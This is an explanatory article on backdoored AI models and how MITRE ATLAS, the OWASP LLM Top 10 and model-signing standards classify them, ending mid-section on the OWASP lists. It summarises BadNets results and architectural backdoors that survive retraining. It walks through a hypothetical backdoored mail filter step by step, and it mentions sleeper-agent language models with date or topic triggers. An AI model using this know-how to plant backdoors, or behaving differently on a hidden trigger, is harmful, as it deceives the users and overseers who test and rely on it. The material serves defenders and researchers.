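# Backdoored AI models in MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 and machine-learning supply-chain standards

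## What a backdoored model is and what the frameworks are for

A backdoored AI model is a machine-learning model with a planted behaviour. It works as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but does what an attacker chose when a particular pattern, phrase or condition is present. The planted behaviour is the backdoor, and the pattern, phrase or condition that activates it is the trigger. Some writers use "trojan" to mean the same thing as "backdoor". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a trojan as a hard-to-detect malicious change that alters what a model does on a signal from the attacker.

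Security teams look up threats like this in reference works. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacker techniques. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks to software built on large language models (LLMs). A group of standards adapted from software engineering covers signing files and recording where they came from, and researchers keep their own taxonomies. Backdoored models are relevant to all of these, but appear in different places in them, largely because the works were written for different purposes.

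### Weights, training, hubs and hashes

Most of the models at issue are neural networks. A neural network has an architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and weights, or parameters, which are the many numbers those calculations use. During training, a program feeds the network examples, compares its outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset for a specific task.

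Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many organisations download a finished one from a model hub, a website where people publish models. Hugging Face is the best known. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a security scanner that had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face.

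A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single byte of the file produces a different hash, so a user who knows the publisher's hash can check that a downloaded copy is identical to the original. The hash carries no information about how the model behaves.

### A stop sign with a sticker on it

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They used a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs to train a detector to distinguish stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and changed the label on the stickered stop signs to "speed limit". Then they trained an ordinary detector on the original and altered images together, without changing its architecture. The detector handled plain stop signs normally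 but labelled most stickered ones as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a backdoored model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. For example, a hypothetical mail filter that correctly sorts 970 of 1,000 ordinary messages has a clean accuracy of 97%. If it also passes 190 of 200 spam messages containing the trigger phrase as legitimate, its attack success rate is 95%. The attacker needs both rates to be high, because a filter that sorts ordinary mail badly will not stay in use long enough for the attacker to use the trigger.

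Gu and colleagues state the same two goals formally. Let P(x) equal 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let a* be the accuracy that a buyer demands on a private test set. The attacker looks for weights that satisfy two conditions:

- accuracy on the buyer's test set is at least a*;
- for every x with P(x) = 1, the model outputs an attacker-chosen label that differs from the one an honestly trained model would give.

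They trained one detector for each of three stickers, with these results:

| Detector | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | n/a |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages show no sign of a backdoor, and the flower detector's is even higher than that of the detector without one. But the third column shows that accuracy on plain speed-limit signs fell by twelve points with the bomb sticker. A buyer who had a detector without a backdoor for comparison and checked each class separately would have noticed the drop. A buyer who has outsourced the training generally has no such comparison, and would probably mistake the drop for an ordinary weakness.

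An attack success rate also needs a control, because a sticker can cause errors even in a model with no backdoor. In a related experiment, where the attacker wanted any wrong label, the yellow square alone cut the clean detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored detector's accuracy on the same kind of image was 1.3%, so the sticker itself explains only a small part of the effect.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

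Developers normally test a model on a validation set, a sample of ordinary inputs that they kept out of training. If none of them contains the trigger, the test measures only clean accuracy, which the attacker took care to preserve. In an earlier experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They had checked that this corner was always dark in the dataset, so no test image could set off the backdoor by accident. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without the backdoor, and in some runs it was lower.

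Data poisoning means altering training data to change what a model learns, and such tests do detect its cruder forms. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who corrupted 10% of the training data made a model misclassify one class 99% of the time, and they point out that a validation set would reveal the damage. Vassilev and colleagues likewise say that attacks that degrade a model's overall performance can usually be detected from standard performance metrics. A backdoor escapes detection because it causes damage only on inputs that the tester does not have.

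Guessing the trigger is impractical. If the trigger is a phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion candidates, and a tester does not know in advance that it is a phrase or what the model will do when it appears. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* notes that such changes in language models are hard to test for because behaviour may not change until the trigger arrives. Specialised detection methods exist, but they differ from the accuracy test that most buyers run.

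Adapting a backdoored model to a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign detector, kept its early layers and retrained the last three on clean Swedish signs. The resulting model scored 74.9% on plain Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of an equivalent model without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger sticker, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the model without the backdoor. This effect is much weaker than in the original detector, but an attacker can strengthen it before handing the model over. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to the sticker by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on stickered Swedish signs and to 68.3% on plain ones.

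### Three ways in

Childress and colleagues distinguish three places where an attacker can insert a backdoor: the training data, the weights and the architecture. These places differ mainly in the access the attacker needs.

Poisoning the training data requires the least access, because the attacker only has to get altered examples into the dataset and never needs to see the model. Someone who contributes to a public dataset could do this, as could a data vendor, a labelling contractor or the owner of a web page that ends up in a training crawl. The amount of altered data needed varies widely between attacks. In the digit experiment, the backdoor worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set.

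To alter the weights or the training process, an attacker must control the model at some point. A cloud company that trains models for customers, an employee with access to the training system, and a stranger who downloads a popular model, fine-tunes it and publishes the result on a hub all have that control. The malicious trainer in Gu and colleagues' threat model may add poisoned examples, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. Vassilev and colleagues also list participants in federated learning as possible attackers. In federated learning, many parties train one shared model and each sends in its own updates.

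The third route leaves the weights alone and changes the structure of the network, for instance by adding a branch of calculations that stays inactive until it detects the trigger and then overrides the normal output. Anyone who writes the model's architecture, or controls the software that converts a trained model into the format in which it will run, can do this. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) demonstrated that such a backdoor survives retraining from scratch on a new dataset, because retraining replaces only the weights. In a later experiment by Langford and colleagues, reported by Childress and colleagues, the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time after the experimenters reset every weight and retrained on clean images. The success rate of a conventional backdoor fell below 2% under the same treatment.

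These routes overlap, which makes the terminology confusing. Data poisoning is a way to insert a backdoor, while a weight backdoor is one stored in the model's numerical parameters, with no malicious program code in the file. The same attack can be both, because training a model on poisoned data puts the backdoor in its weights. The survey by Childress and colleagues correctly describes BadNets as both a prototypical case of data poisoning and a weight backdoor. Model poisoning usually means interference with the weights or the training process, though frameworks differ on how to separate it from data poisoning. A malicious model file differs from all of these in that it runs the attacker's code on the computer that loads it, regardless of what the model has learned.

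However an attacker plants a backdoor, the trigger must still reach the model in use. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, meaning the inputs a model receives after training. An attacker who backdoors a mail filter, for example, must later send mail containing the trigger. Planting the backdoor and triggering it may happen months apart and involve different systems, which affects how a catalogue records them.

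### What each kind of framework is for

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional computer intrusions. MITRE (2023) lists uses for ATLAS that include informing analysts and developers of realistic threats, supporting threat assessments and internal red teaming (staged attacks on one's own systems), understanding adversary behaviour, and reporting real attacks. ATLAS is organised by the attacker's aim at each step. Each aim is called a tactic, and under it are techniques, the methods an attacker might use to achieve it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), in data version 2026.07, has sixteen tactics, and fourteen of their descriptions begin "The adversary is trying to". The content changes quickly, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham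 and Dotter, 2026) reported in May that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) describes the 3 August 2026 edition of its LLM list as a guide to the most critical risks, with attack scenarios and mitigations, for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers. Because the list is limited to ten risks, the ranking matters a great deal. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) said that contributors had checked expert judgement against thousands of real incidents for this edition. That is a sensible way to rank most risks, but it suits backdoors less well because victims seldom notice them, so they seldom appear in incident records. A low count could mean either that backdoor attacks are rare or that they succeed without being noticed.

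Supply-chain standards give the user of an artifact a way to check its origin and integrity; they do not catalogue attacks. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets guidelines that producers can follow and that consumers can use to decide whether to trust a software package. Its build track is meant to give confidence that nobody has tampered with the software and that it can be traced to its source. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, takes a similar approach to AI with a specification for signing models, in which a signature ties a set of files to an identifiable signer. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), verification confirms that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". It does not check whether the creators' intentions were good or their training data was clean.

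Research taxonomies are meant to help researchers compare attacks. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. They say they want to create a common language because different communities use the same terms differently. Childress and colleagues sort attacks more narrowly, by the part of the model that the attacker changes.

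Because these purposes differ, the same attack can be described in several ways. Suppose someone fine-tunes an open language model on poisoned examples so that it lets through any email containing a certain odd phrase, then publishes it on a hub under their own name. A company downloads it as a mail filter, and some months later the attacker sends messages with the phrase. An analyst who classifies the attack by the attacker's aims would record preparing the model, getting it into the company, and using the trigger as separate steps. In a risk list for application builders, the attack would more naturally appear as one problem, the adoption of an untrustworthy model. The file would pass a signature check because it is exactly what its publisher released. A researcher would classify the attack by the poisoned examples and the attacker's control over training.

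Changing one detail of the attack changes how some of these schemes classify it, but not others. If the attacker edits the weights directly instead of poisoning data, the research classification changes, but the company's filter has the same fault. If the attacker secretly replaces a reputable publisher's signed file with the backdoored one, the signature check fails, which warns the company. If the attacker instead slips the poisoned examples into a public dataset that the publisher then uses to train its own model, the signature is valid again, but this time the signer is honest.

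## MITRE ATLAS: one attack spread over several techniques

MITRE ATLAS has no single entry for a backdoored model. An analyst who traces even a simple backdoor attack from preparation to effect can cite ten techniques under seven tactics. The identifiers and definitions below come from MITRE's July 2026 data file (version 2026.07). MITRE releases updates monthly, so these entries can go out of date quickly, and it is worth checking the version number at the top of the latest file before citing one.

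### The matrix

The ATLAS matrix has a column for each tactic, listing the techniques that serve it. Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. An entry's identifier shows its level. AML.TA0006 is the tactic Persistence, AML.T0018 is the technique Manipulate AI Model, and AML.T0018.000 is its sub-technique Poison AI Model.

The columns run from Reconnaissance and Resource Development through Initial Access, AI Model Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, AI Attack Staging and Command and Control to Exfiltration and Impact. This order only roughly matches the sequence of events in an intrusion. For example, AI Attack Staging, where the attacker prepares an attack on the target model, is ten places after Initial Access, but someone who backdoors a model before uploading it to a hub finishes that preparation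 before the victim has downloaded anything.

MITRE cross-references fourteen of the ATLAS tactics to ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Poisoning a model, testing the backdoor and later inserting the trigger all fall under AI Attack Staging, so a security team that organises its monitoring by ATT&CK has no existing category for the steps specific to backdoors.

A technique can appear under more than one tactic. When MITRE writes up an attack as a case study, it records a chain of steps, each with one technique, one tactic and a pointer to the next step. If a technique has two tactics, the writer must choose between them or record the technique twice.

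MITRE also tags each technique with the kinds of system it applies to. Roughly, Predictive AI means models that classify or forecast, Generative AI means models that produce text or images, Agentic AI means systems that act through software tools, and Enterprise means ordinary computer systems. MITRE separately rates each technique's maturity by whether it has worked in research, in a realistic demonstration or in a real attack.

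The catalogue has grown quickly. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 data had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, that October. Cunningham and Dotter report that one industry collaboration had contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques by May 2026, and they single out AI agents and language models as an area of expansion.

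### The entries relevant to backdoors

| Entry | Identifier | Tactic | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | AML.T0115.000 | Resource Development | All |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | AML.T0115.001 | Resource Development | All |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | AML.T0010.002 | Initial Access | All |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | AML.T0010.003 | Initial Access | All |
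| User Execution: Unsafe AI Artifacts | AML.T0011.000 | Execution | All |
| Training Data Poisoning | AML.T0020 | Persistence | All |
| Manipulate AI Model: Poison AI Model | AML.T0018.000 | AI Attack Staging; Persistence | All |
| Manipulate AI Model: Modify AI Model Architecture | AML.T0018.001 | AI Attack Staging; Persistence | All |
| Manipulate AI Model: Embed Malware | AML.T0018.002 | AI Attack Staging; Persistence | All |
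| Manipulate AI Model: Modify Prompt Construction Logic | AML.T0018.003 | AI Attack Staging; Persistence | Generative, agentic |
| Craft Adversarial Data: Insert Backdoor Trigger | AML.T0043.004 | AI Attack Staging | Predictive |

Training Data Poisoning covers changes to the data that a model learns from. The attacker may add, remove or modify samples, alter labels or annotations, or interfere with how a developer collects data and feedback. According to MITRE, this can cause targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, worse performance, or backdoors that specific inputs activate. The attacker can get into a training pipeline and change the data there, or induce the victim to adopt a dataset that is already poisoned.

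Manipulate AI Model covers changes to the model itself or to components packaged with it. In its July 2026 definition, a manipulated model may behave as expected under ordinary conditions and turn malicious only for "selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions", which is the central feature of a backdoor. The sub-techniques differ in which part of the package the attacker changes.

Poison AI Model covers attacks that change a model's weights, whether by editing them directly, training the model on poisoned data, fine-tuning it further or interfering with its training in some other way. It overlaps with Training Data Poisoning, and the two definitions contain no rule for choosing between them. A workable convention is to cite Training Data Poisoning when the attacker alters data that somebody else will train on, and Poison AI Model when the attacker runs the training or edits the weights.

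Modify AI Model Architecture covers adding or removing layers and adding operations before or after the model's own. In one of MITRE's examples, an attacker inserts a second network of their own into the model's calculations to change the output depending on the input. MITRE describes this as effectively a backdoor, and it is the same kind of attack as the architectural backdoors that Childress and colleagues survey. The sub-technique also includes changes that don't involve triggers, such as operations that increase the computation needed to run the model.

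Embed Malware covers attacks that add malicious code to a saved model file. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle format, can contain commands that run when a computer loads the file.

Modify Prompt Construction Logic is the newest of the four, created on 31 July 2026. Software usually wraps a user's message in a template before passing it to a language model. The template marks who is speaking and adds standing instructions. Formats such as GGUF can store it in the same file as the weights. An attacker who edits the template can insert hidden instructions into later requests, redirect tool use or alter the output without changing the weights.

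MITRE has separate techniques for the attacker's and the victim's sides of delivery. Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts covers uploading a new or altered model or dataset to a hub, code repository or similar channel, and AI Supply Chain Compromise covers the victim's adoption of it. The Data form of the compromise also covers attacks on outside labelling services, where the attacker corrupts the labels of a private dataset. The Model form mainly concerns organisations that download a model and fine-tune it on a smaller private dataset. Both the publishing and adoption entries include models with malicious behaviour and files with malicious code, so an analyst needs another entry to show which of these an incident involved.

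The unsafe-artifact form of User Execution applies when the victim loads or uses the artifact. The artifact may be a saved model, template, configuration file or other bundled component, and it may still work as the victim expects. The attack does not have to exploit a software vulnerability.

Insert Backdoor Trigger is a sub-technique of Craft Adversarial Data, which mostly concerns inputs crafted to fool an otherwise normal model. In this sub-technique, the attacker adds a "perceptual trigger" to inference data, the inputs a model receives in use. People may be unable to see or recognise the trigger. MITRE describes the sub-technique as a companion to Poison AI Model.

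### One backdoor from preparation to effect

MITRE has not published a chain of techniques for the hypothetical mail filter described earlier, which lets through any email containing a certain phrase, but the July definitions support the following one.

1. The attacker downloads an open model and a collection of ordinary emails. This is Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), under Resource Development.
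2. The attacker fine-tunes the model on poisoned emails. This is Poison AI Model, under AI Attack Staging.
3. The attacker tries the phrase on a private copy of the model. This is Verify Attack (AML.T0042), also under AI Attack Staging.
4. The attacker opens an account on the hub and uploads the model. The entries are Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) and Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models, both under Resource Development.
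5. The company downloads the model. This is AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model, under Initial Access.
6. The company loads the model and runs it on incoming mail. The closest entry is Unsafe AI Artifacts, under Execution.
7. The filter stays in service for months. This is Poison AI Model again, now under Persistence.
8. The attacker writes to an employee, so that a message reaches the model through the company's mail system. This is AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047), under AI Model Access.
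9. The message contains the phrase. This is Insert Backdoor Trigger, under AI Attack Staging.
10. The filter lets the message through. This is Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), which MITRE places under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. For a filter that is supposed to stop attacks, Defense Evasion fits best.

The fit is loose in two places. At step 6, Unsafe AI Artifacts seems to cover a backdoored model, since MITRE includes saved models that cause harm when the victim uses them for inference. But the tactic above it, Execution, refers to running the attacker's code on a computer. The mail filter contains no such code. The company's own software performs ordinary calculations with numbers the attacker chose. An analyst can reasonably cite the technique, but a colleague who sees "Execution" in the report may start looking for malware that does not exist.

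Step 9 is hard to classify because MITRE tags Insert Backdoor Trigger as applying only to predictive AI. The mail filter sorts messages into two classes, which is a predictive task, but its model was built to generate text, so either tag is defensible. If the company used the same model to draft replies, it would clearly be generative AI. The tags would then exclude both Insert Backdoor Trigger and Evade AI Model, leaving no obvious entry for the trigger. Its result would fit most naturally under External Harms (AML.T0048), a general category for financial, reputational and other damage.

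Under Defense Evasion, ATLAS lists several ways an attacker can make step 5 more likely. AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111) means building up a credible publishing history, downloads and GitHub stars. In an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109), the attacker publishes a harmless version first, then a malicious one once people rely on it. Masquerading (AML.T0074) includes taking over the name of a deleted or renamed hub account, so that software still pointing to the old address downloads the attacker's files.

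The chain changes if the attacker instead poisons a public dataset and an honest publisher trains the filter on it. Large datasets often consist of a list of web addresses, and MITRE describes attackers buying expired domains from such lists and replacing the content there (AML.T0008.002). The chain then continues with Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data, and Training Data Poisoning. The publisher is the first victim, and the company becomes the second when it downloads the finished model. The chain must then include another Initial Access step for the company, which the attacker may never have heard of.

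Under Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), MITRE notes that compromised credentials may give an attacker permission to change models and data used in development or production. The attacker can then carry out Poison AI Model or Training Data Poisoning directly, without going through a hub or a public dataset.

### From "Backdoor ML Model" to "Manipulate AI Model"

AML.T0018, Manipulate AI Model, was formerly called Backdoor ML Model. The old name referred to a result, a model with hidden behaviour. The current name refers to an action and is broad enough to include changes that leave no backdoor, such as malware in a model file.

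The dates in the July file suggest that the reorganisation happened in April 2025. The technique and its sub-techniques for weights and architecture are dated as created on 13 May 2021. Embed Malware is dated 9 April 2025, the same day MITRE last modified eleven of the sixteen tactics, including AI Attack Staging. MITRE's list of updates also includes one for April 2025. Around this time MITRE seems to have replaced "ML" with "AI" throughout the catalogue. Train Proxy via Gathered ML Artifacts, an entry in an older copy of ATLAS kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, is named Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts in the July 2026 file. The evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that the reorganisation and the renaming came in the same release.

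The definition later changed again, and MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model*, a page in its companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, preserves an intermediate wording. It lists changes to weights, changes to architecture and embedded malware, which match the three sub-techniques that existed between April 2025 and July 2026. It says that manipulation gives the attacker a persistent change in the system, but it doesn't mention triggers or behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, so a reader could miss that the tampering might stay hidden during tests.

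The revision of 31 July 2026 put conditional behaviour back into the definition, though without the word "backdoor". On the same day, MITRE revised the data-poisoning entry (AML.T0020), formerly Poison Training Data, and created Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115). The July file no longer includes AML.T0019, Publish Poisoned Datasets, or AML.T0058, Publish Poisoned Models. The new technique has a sub-technique for each, so a team with older records can map AML.T0019 to AML.T0115.000 and AML.T0058 to AML.T0115.001. The July text of AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data still refers to AML.T0020 by its old name.

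These revisions affect anyone who maintains a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's entries to another's. A crosswalk from early 2025 may equate AML.T0018 with backdoors, but in the July 2026 edition that identifier also covers malware and general sabotage. Because the identifier is still valid, software will accept it without an error. The withdrawn identifiers are less dangerous because looking them up fails visibly.

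### Poisoning as preparation and as persistence

MITRE places Manipulate AI Model under both AI Attack Staging and Persistence, treating a poisoned model as something that the attacker prepares and that keeps working afterwards. The Persistence label is reasonable because MITRE defines persistence as keeping access to systems across restarts, changed credentials and similar interruptions, and a backdoor in the weights survives all of these. It may partly survive retraining too, as it did in Gu and colleagues' experiment with Swedish traffic signs.

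However, the tactic's definition also assumes that the attacker has a foothold to maintain. In the mail-filter example, the attacker keeps influence over whether the filter delivers a message, but has no account or running program on the company's network. Closing accounts and resetting passwords, the usual ways to evict an intruder, would not remove that influence, so the company would have to replace the filter.

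Training Data Poisoning appears only under Persistence, which fits an intruder tampering with a pipeline they have already entered better than an attacker who poisons a public dataset before any contact with a victim. In the second case, the preparatory work falls under Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets. Someone who reads only the AI Attack Staging column will therefore find weight poisoning but not data poisoning, even though both can produce the same backdoored model.

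According to MITRE's July text, the behaviour may remain in a trained model after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. Deleting a bad dataset therefore doesn't fix models already trained on it. Incident responders also have to find every model that used the dataset, which is possible only if someone kept a record.

### Triggers that nobody inserts

The wording of Insert Backdoor Trigger suits images. The stickered stop sign from *BadNets* maps quite precisely onto ATLAS. The sticker falls under Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003), access to the camera's surroundings falls under Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041), and the sign itself is the triggered input. A phrase in an email also fits the technique if "perceptual" in its wording means anything present in the input.

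Some triggers, however, are conditions that arise without the attacker's help. A coding assistant might write insecure code whenever the conversation mentions a year after 2027, or a customer-service model might give out a fraudulent phone number whenever somebody asks about refunds. The passage of time and ordinary customers' questions produce these triggers, so the attacker adds nothing to the inference data and the attack has no steps 8 and 9. The phrase "contexts, or deployment conditions" in the parent entry, Manipulate AI Model, covers such backdoors, but the entry on triggers does not.

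This difference affects defence as well as classification. A security team that assumes backdoors activate as Insert Backdoor Trigger describes will watch for suspicious inputs from outsiders. But if the trigger is a date or a common topic, every input comes from a legitimate user and looks ordinary.

ATLAS also uses the word "trigger" in entries that are not about backdoors. In prompt injection, malicious instructions reach a language model through its input. In the sub-technique LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (AML.T0051.002), these instructions may lie in the victim's environment until a user action or an event sets them off. Activation Triggers (AML.T0084.002) covers the ways AI agents can start work. Neither requires anyone to have tampered with the model.

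### Poisoning without a trigger

Poison AI Model, by contrast, covers too much. According to MITRE, the change in behaviour may affect particular categories in a predictive model, particular topics, concepts or facts in a generative one, or performance in general. None of these requires a trigger, so the technique also includes a spam filter poisoned to perform worse overall and a chatbot poisoned to repeat one false claim about a politician.

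AML.T0018.000 thus covers attacks that need very different tests. A validation set reveals a general loss of accuracy, and a targeted question reveals a false answer on a known topic, but a backdoored model can pass both tests. If a vendor claims that its product detects AML.T0018.000, the buyer should ask which of these attacks the vendor tested, since the vendor could make that claim about a tool that detects only a general loss of accuracy.

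Most weight backdoors belong under Poison AI Model, but its definition never uses the word "backdoor". The word appears in the definitions of Training Data Poisoning and Modify AI Model Architecture, and in the name Insert Backdoor Trigger. Someone who searches for "backdoor" will find those three entries and may miss Poison AI Model, the most relevant one.

### Whether splitting the attack helps

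The argument for splitting is that a defender does not have to stop every step. In the mail-filter attack, the hub's operator could remove the model at step 4, the company could refuse an unknown publisher at step 5, and the mail administrators could catch the message by other means at step 10. Different people control these steps, and a single entry called "backdoor" would give them little idea of which one they could stop. If three controls each stopped 30% of attacks and worked independently, together they would stop about 66%.

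Splitting an attack into techniques also shows where one control can work against several kinds of attack. A rule that allows models only from approved publishers would interfere with step 5 whether the file contained a backdoor or malware. When two attacks differ in a single step, as with a poisoned model and the same model in a rug pull, comparing their chains shows which defences need to change.

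The benefit is smaller for backdoors than for most intrusions because defenders cannot see several of the steps. MITRE says that some AI Attack Staging techniques are difficult to mitigate because attackers can perform them offline, and warns that an attacker who tests on an offline copy may be hard to detect. This applies to steps 2 and 3. At step 9, the mail administrators can see the triggered message, but they have no reason to notice a phrase that means nothing to them. The steps that define the attack are mostly the hardest to observe, and the observable ones, such as downloading a model, look the same when the model has no backdoor.

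The case against splitting is strongest when someone finds a backdoor before anybody has used it. Suppose a researcher discovers the trigger phrase in the company's filter before the attacker has sent any mail containing it. There is then no instance of Insert Backdoor Trigger to record. That leaves Poison AI Model, which would also apply if the attacker had simply made the filter bad at its job. The July definition of the parent entry, Manipulate AI Model, mentions conditional behaviour, but citing the parent loses the information that the fault is in the weights. Nobody can count backdoors by adding up ATLAS identifiers either, because totals for AML.T0018.000 include sabotage without triggers and totals for AML.T0043.004 leave out backdoors that nobody activated.

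Splitting a backdoor attack over several techniques works well enough for planning defences, and on balance MITRE is right to keep the split. It works badly for describing a particular model, but MITRE could fix most of that problem by adding a sub-technique, or even just a tag, for manipulation that takes effect only under a chosen condition. Until then, an analyst who finds a dormant backdoor in a model's weights can cite AML.T0018.000, list AML.T0043.004 as an expected next step if the attacker has to supply the trigger, and write out the trigger and the resulting behaviour in full. The record should also include the ATLAS data version, because the identifiers may mean something different in a later edition.

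## The OWASP lists from 2023 to 2026

In every edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a backdoored model comes under two entries, one on poisoning and one on the supply chain. ATLAS divides a backdoor attack by the attacker's steps, while OWASP separates tampering with a model or its data from acquiring something that another party has tampered with. A company that downloads a backdoored model has both problems, so the two entries have always overlapped. OWASP changed what they cover in both revisions of the list.

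### Numbers that change with each edition

According to Bugcrowd's *OWASP Top 10 Security Threats Facing AI Systems*, OWASP published its first list in August 2023 and has revised it twice since. The next edition has 2025 in its title, although OWASP (2025) dates the English text 18 November 2024. The latest edition appeared on 3 August 2026 according to OWASP's release page, or on 4 August according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

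An OWASP identifier is a rank with a year attached, so the numbers change owners whenever the ranking changes. The three numbers most relevant to backdoors have each had three meanings:

| Identifier | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |

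A ticket that cites "LLM04" without a year could be about an overloaded server, a poisoned model or a bad download. The lists are easy to confuse because pages with old numbering stay online. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* lists Training Data Poisoning as LLM03, its 2023 number, and Bugcrowd presents the 2025 order as the current list.

Press accounts also differ on the 2026 order. Cyber Security News puts Data and Model Poisoning fourth and "Improper Supply Chain" fifth. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, puts Supply Chain fourth and Data and Model Poisoning fifth, and HackerDNA says it confirmed the ranks and titles against OWASP's repository. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* and an SC Media article produced in partnership with the OWASP project give the same order as HackerDNA. The Cyber Security News table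 also contains "Insecure Output Handling", a title from the 2023 list, so it may be based on a draft or be wrong. The identifiers to use are LLM04:2026 for Supply Chain and LLM05:2026 for Data and Model Poisoning.

Both entries fell one place between 2025 and 2026 because Excessive Agency, which concerns models with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need, rose past them from sixth to third. The lower ranks are therefore weak evidence that OWASP's contributors worry less about backdoors than before.

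### The 2023 list: poisoned data and bought-in models

CrowdStrike says the 2023 poisoning entry covers attackers who insert harmful or misleading data into a training corpus or fine-tuning dataset. The entry's title, Training Data Poisoning, limits it to data. Editing a model's weights directly does not poison any training data, so that attack fits better under Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, provided the victim obtained the model from someone else.

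Besides vulnerable software packages, OWASP's examples for the supply-chain entry already included vulnerable pretrained models and poisoned crowd-sourced data. The overlap therefore dates from the first edition. A company that trained on a poisoned public dataset could cite either entry.

Neither title describes an attack in which an employee with access to a company's model storage edits the weights of a model that the company trained itself. Such an attack alters no training data and involves no supplier.

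### The 2025 list: "model" enters the title

In the 2025 edition, Training Data Poisoning became Data and Model Poisoning, and Supply Chain rose from fifth to third, according to SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]*. The new poisoning title also covers the employee who edits weights, but the definition under it covers only data poisoning, which OWASP describes as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data. Embedding converts text into lists of numbers that software can compare. OWASP does not define model poisoning separately, though it later warns that models from shared repositories can carry risks "beyond data poisoning".

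OWASP's example of such a risk is malicious pickling, which produces a malicious model file and not a backdoor in the weights. Immediately afterwards, OWASP warns that a backdoor could make a model a "sleeper agent". A reader could easily take the two for variants of one problem, especially as the entry's references use "backdoor" in two senses. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is about language models with trigger-activated behaviour, while an article by the security company JFrog uses "silent backdoor" for code in Hugging Face models that gives an attacker control of the computer.

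Triggered behaviour is a fairly small part of the 2025 entry. Only one of OWASP's five attack scenarios involves a trigger. In that scenario, the backdoor might let an attacker bypass authentication, extract data or run hidden commands. The other four concern biased, toxic or false outputs, and two of those mention prompt injection as a way of causing them. None of OWASP's five common examples of the vulnerability involves a trigger, and one is about users entering confidential information that later appears in outputs. Bugcrowd summarises the entry as manipulation of training or fine-tuning data "to change model behavior on a trigger", which makes it sound much more specific to backdoors than it is.

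OWASP's 2025 text added tampered models and model files from public repositories, a more important change for backdoors than the longer list of stages at which data can be poisoned. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* describes the main change from 2023 as an expansion from training to pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval from external sources. This seems overstated, because the 2023 entry already included fine-tuning data, according to CrowdStrike, and the 2025 text names embedding, not retrieval, as the third stage.

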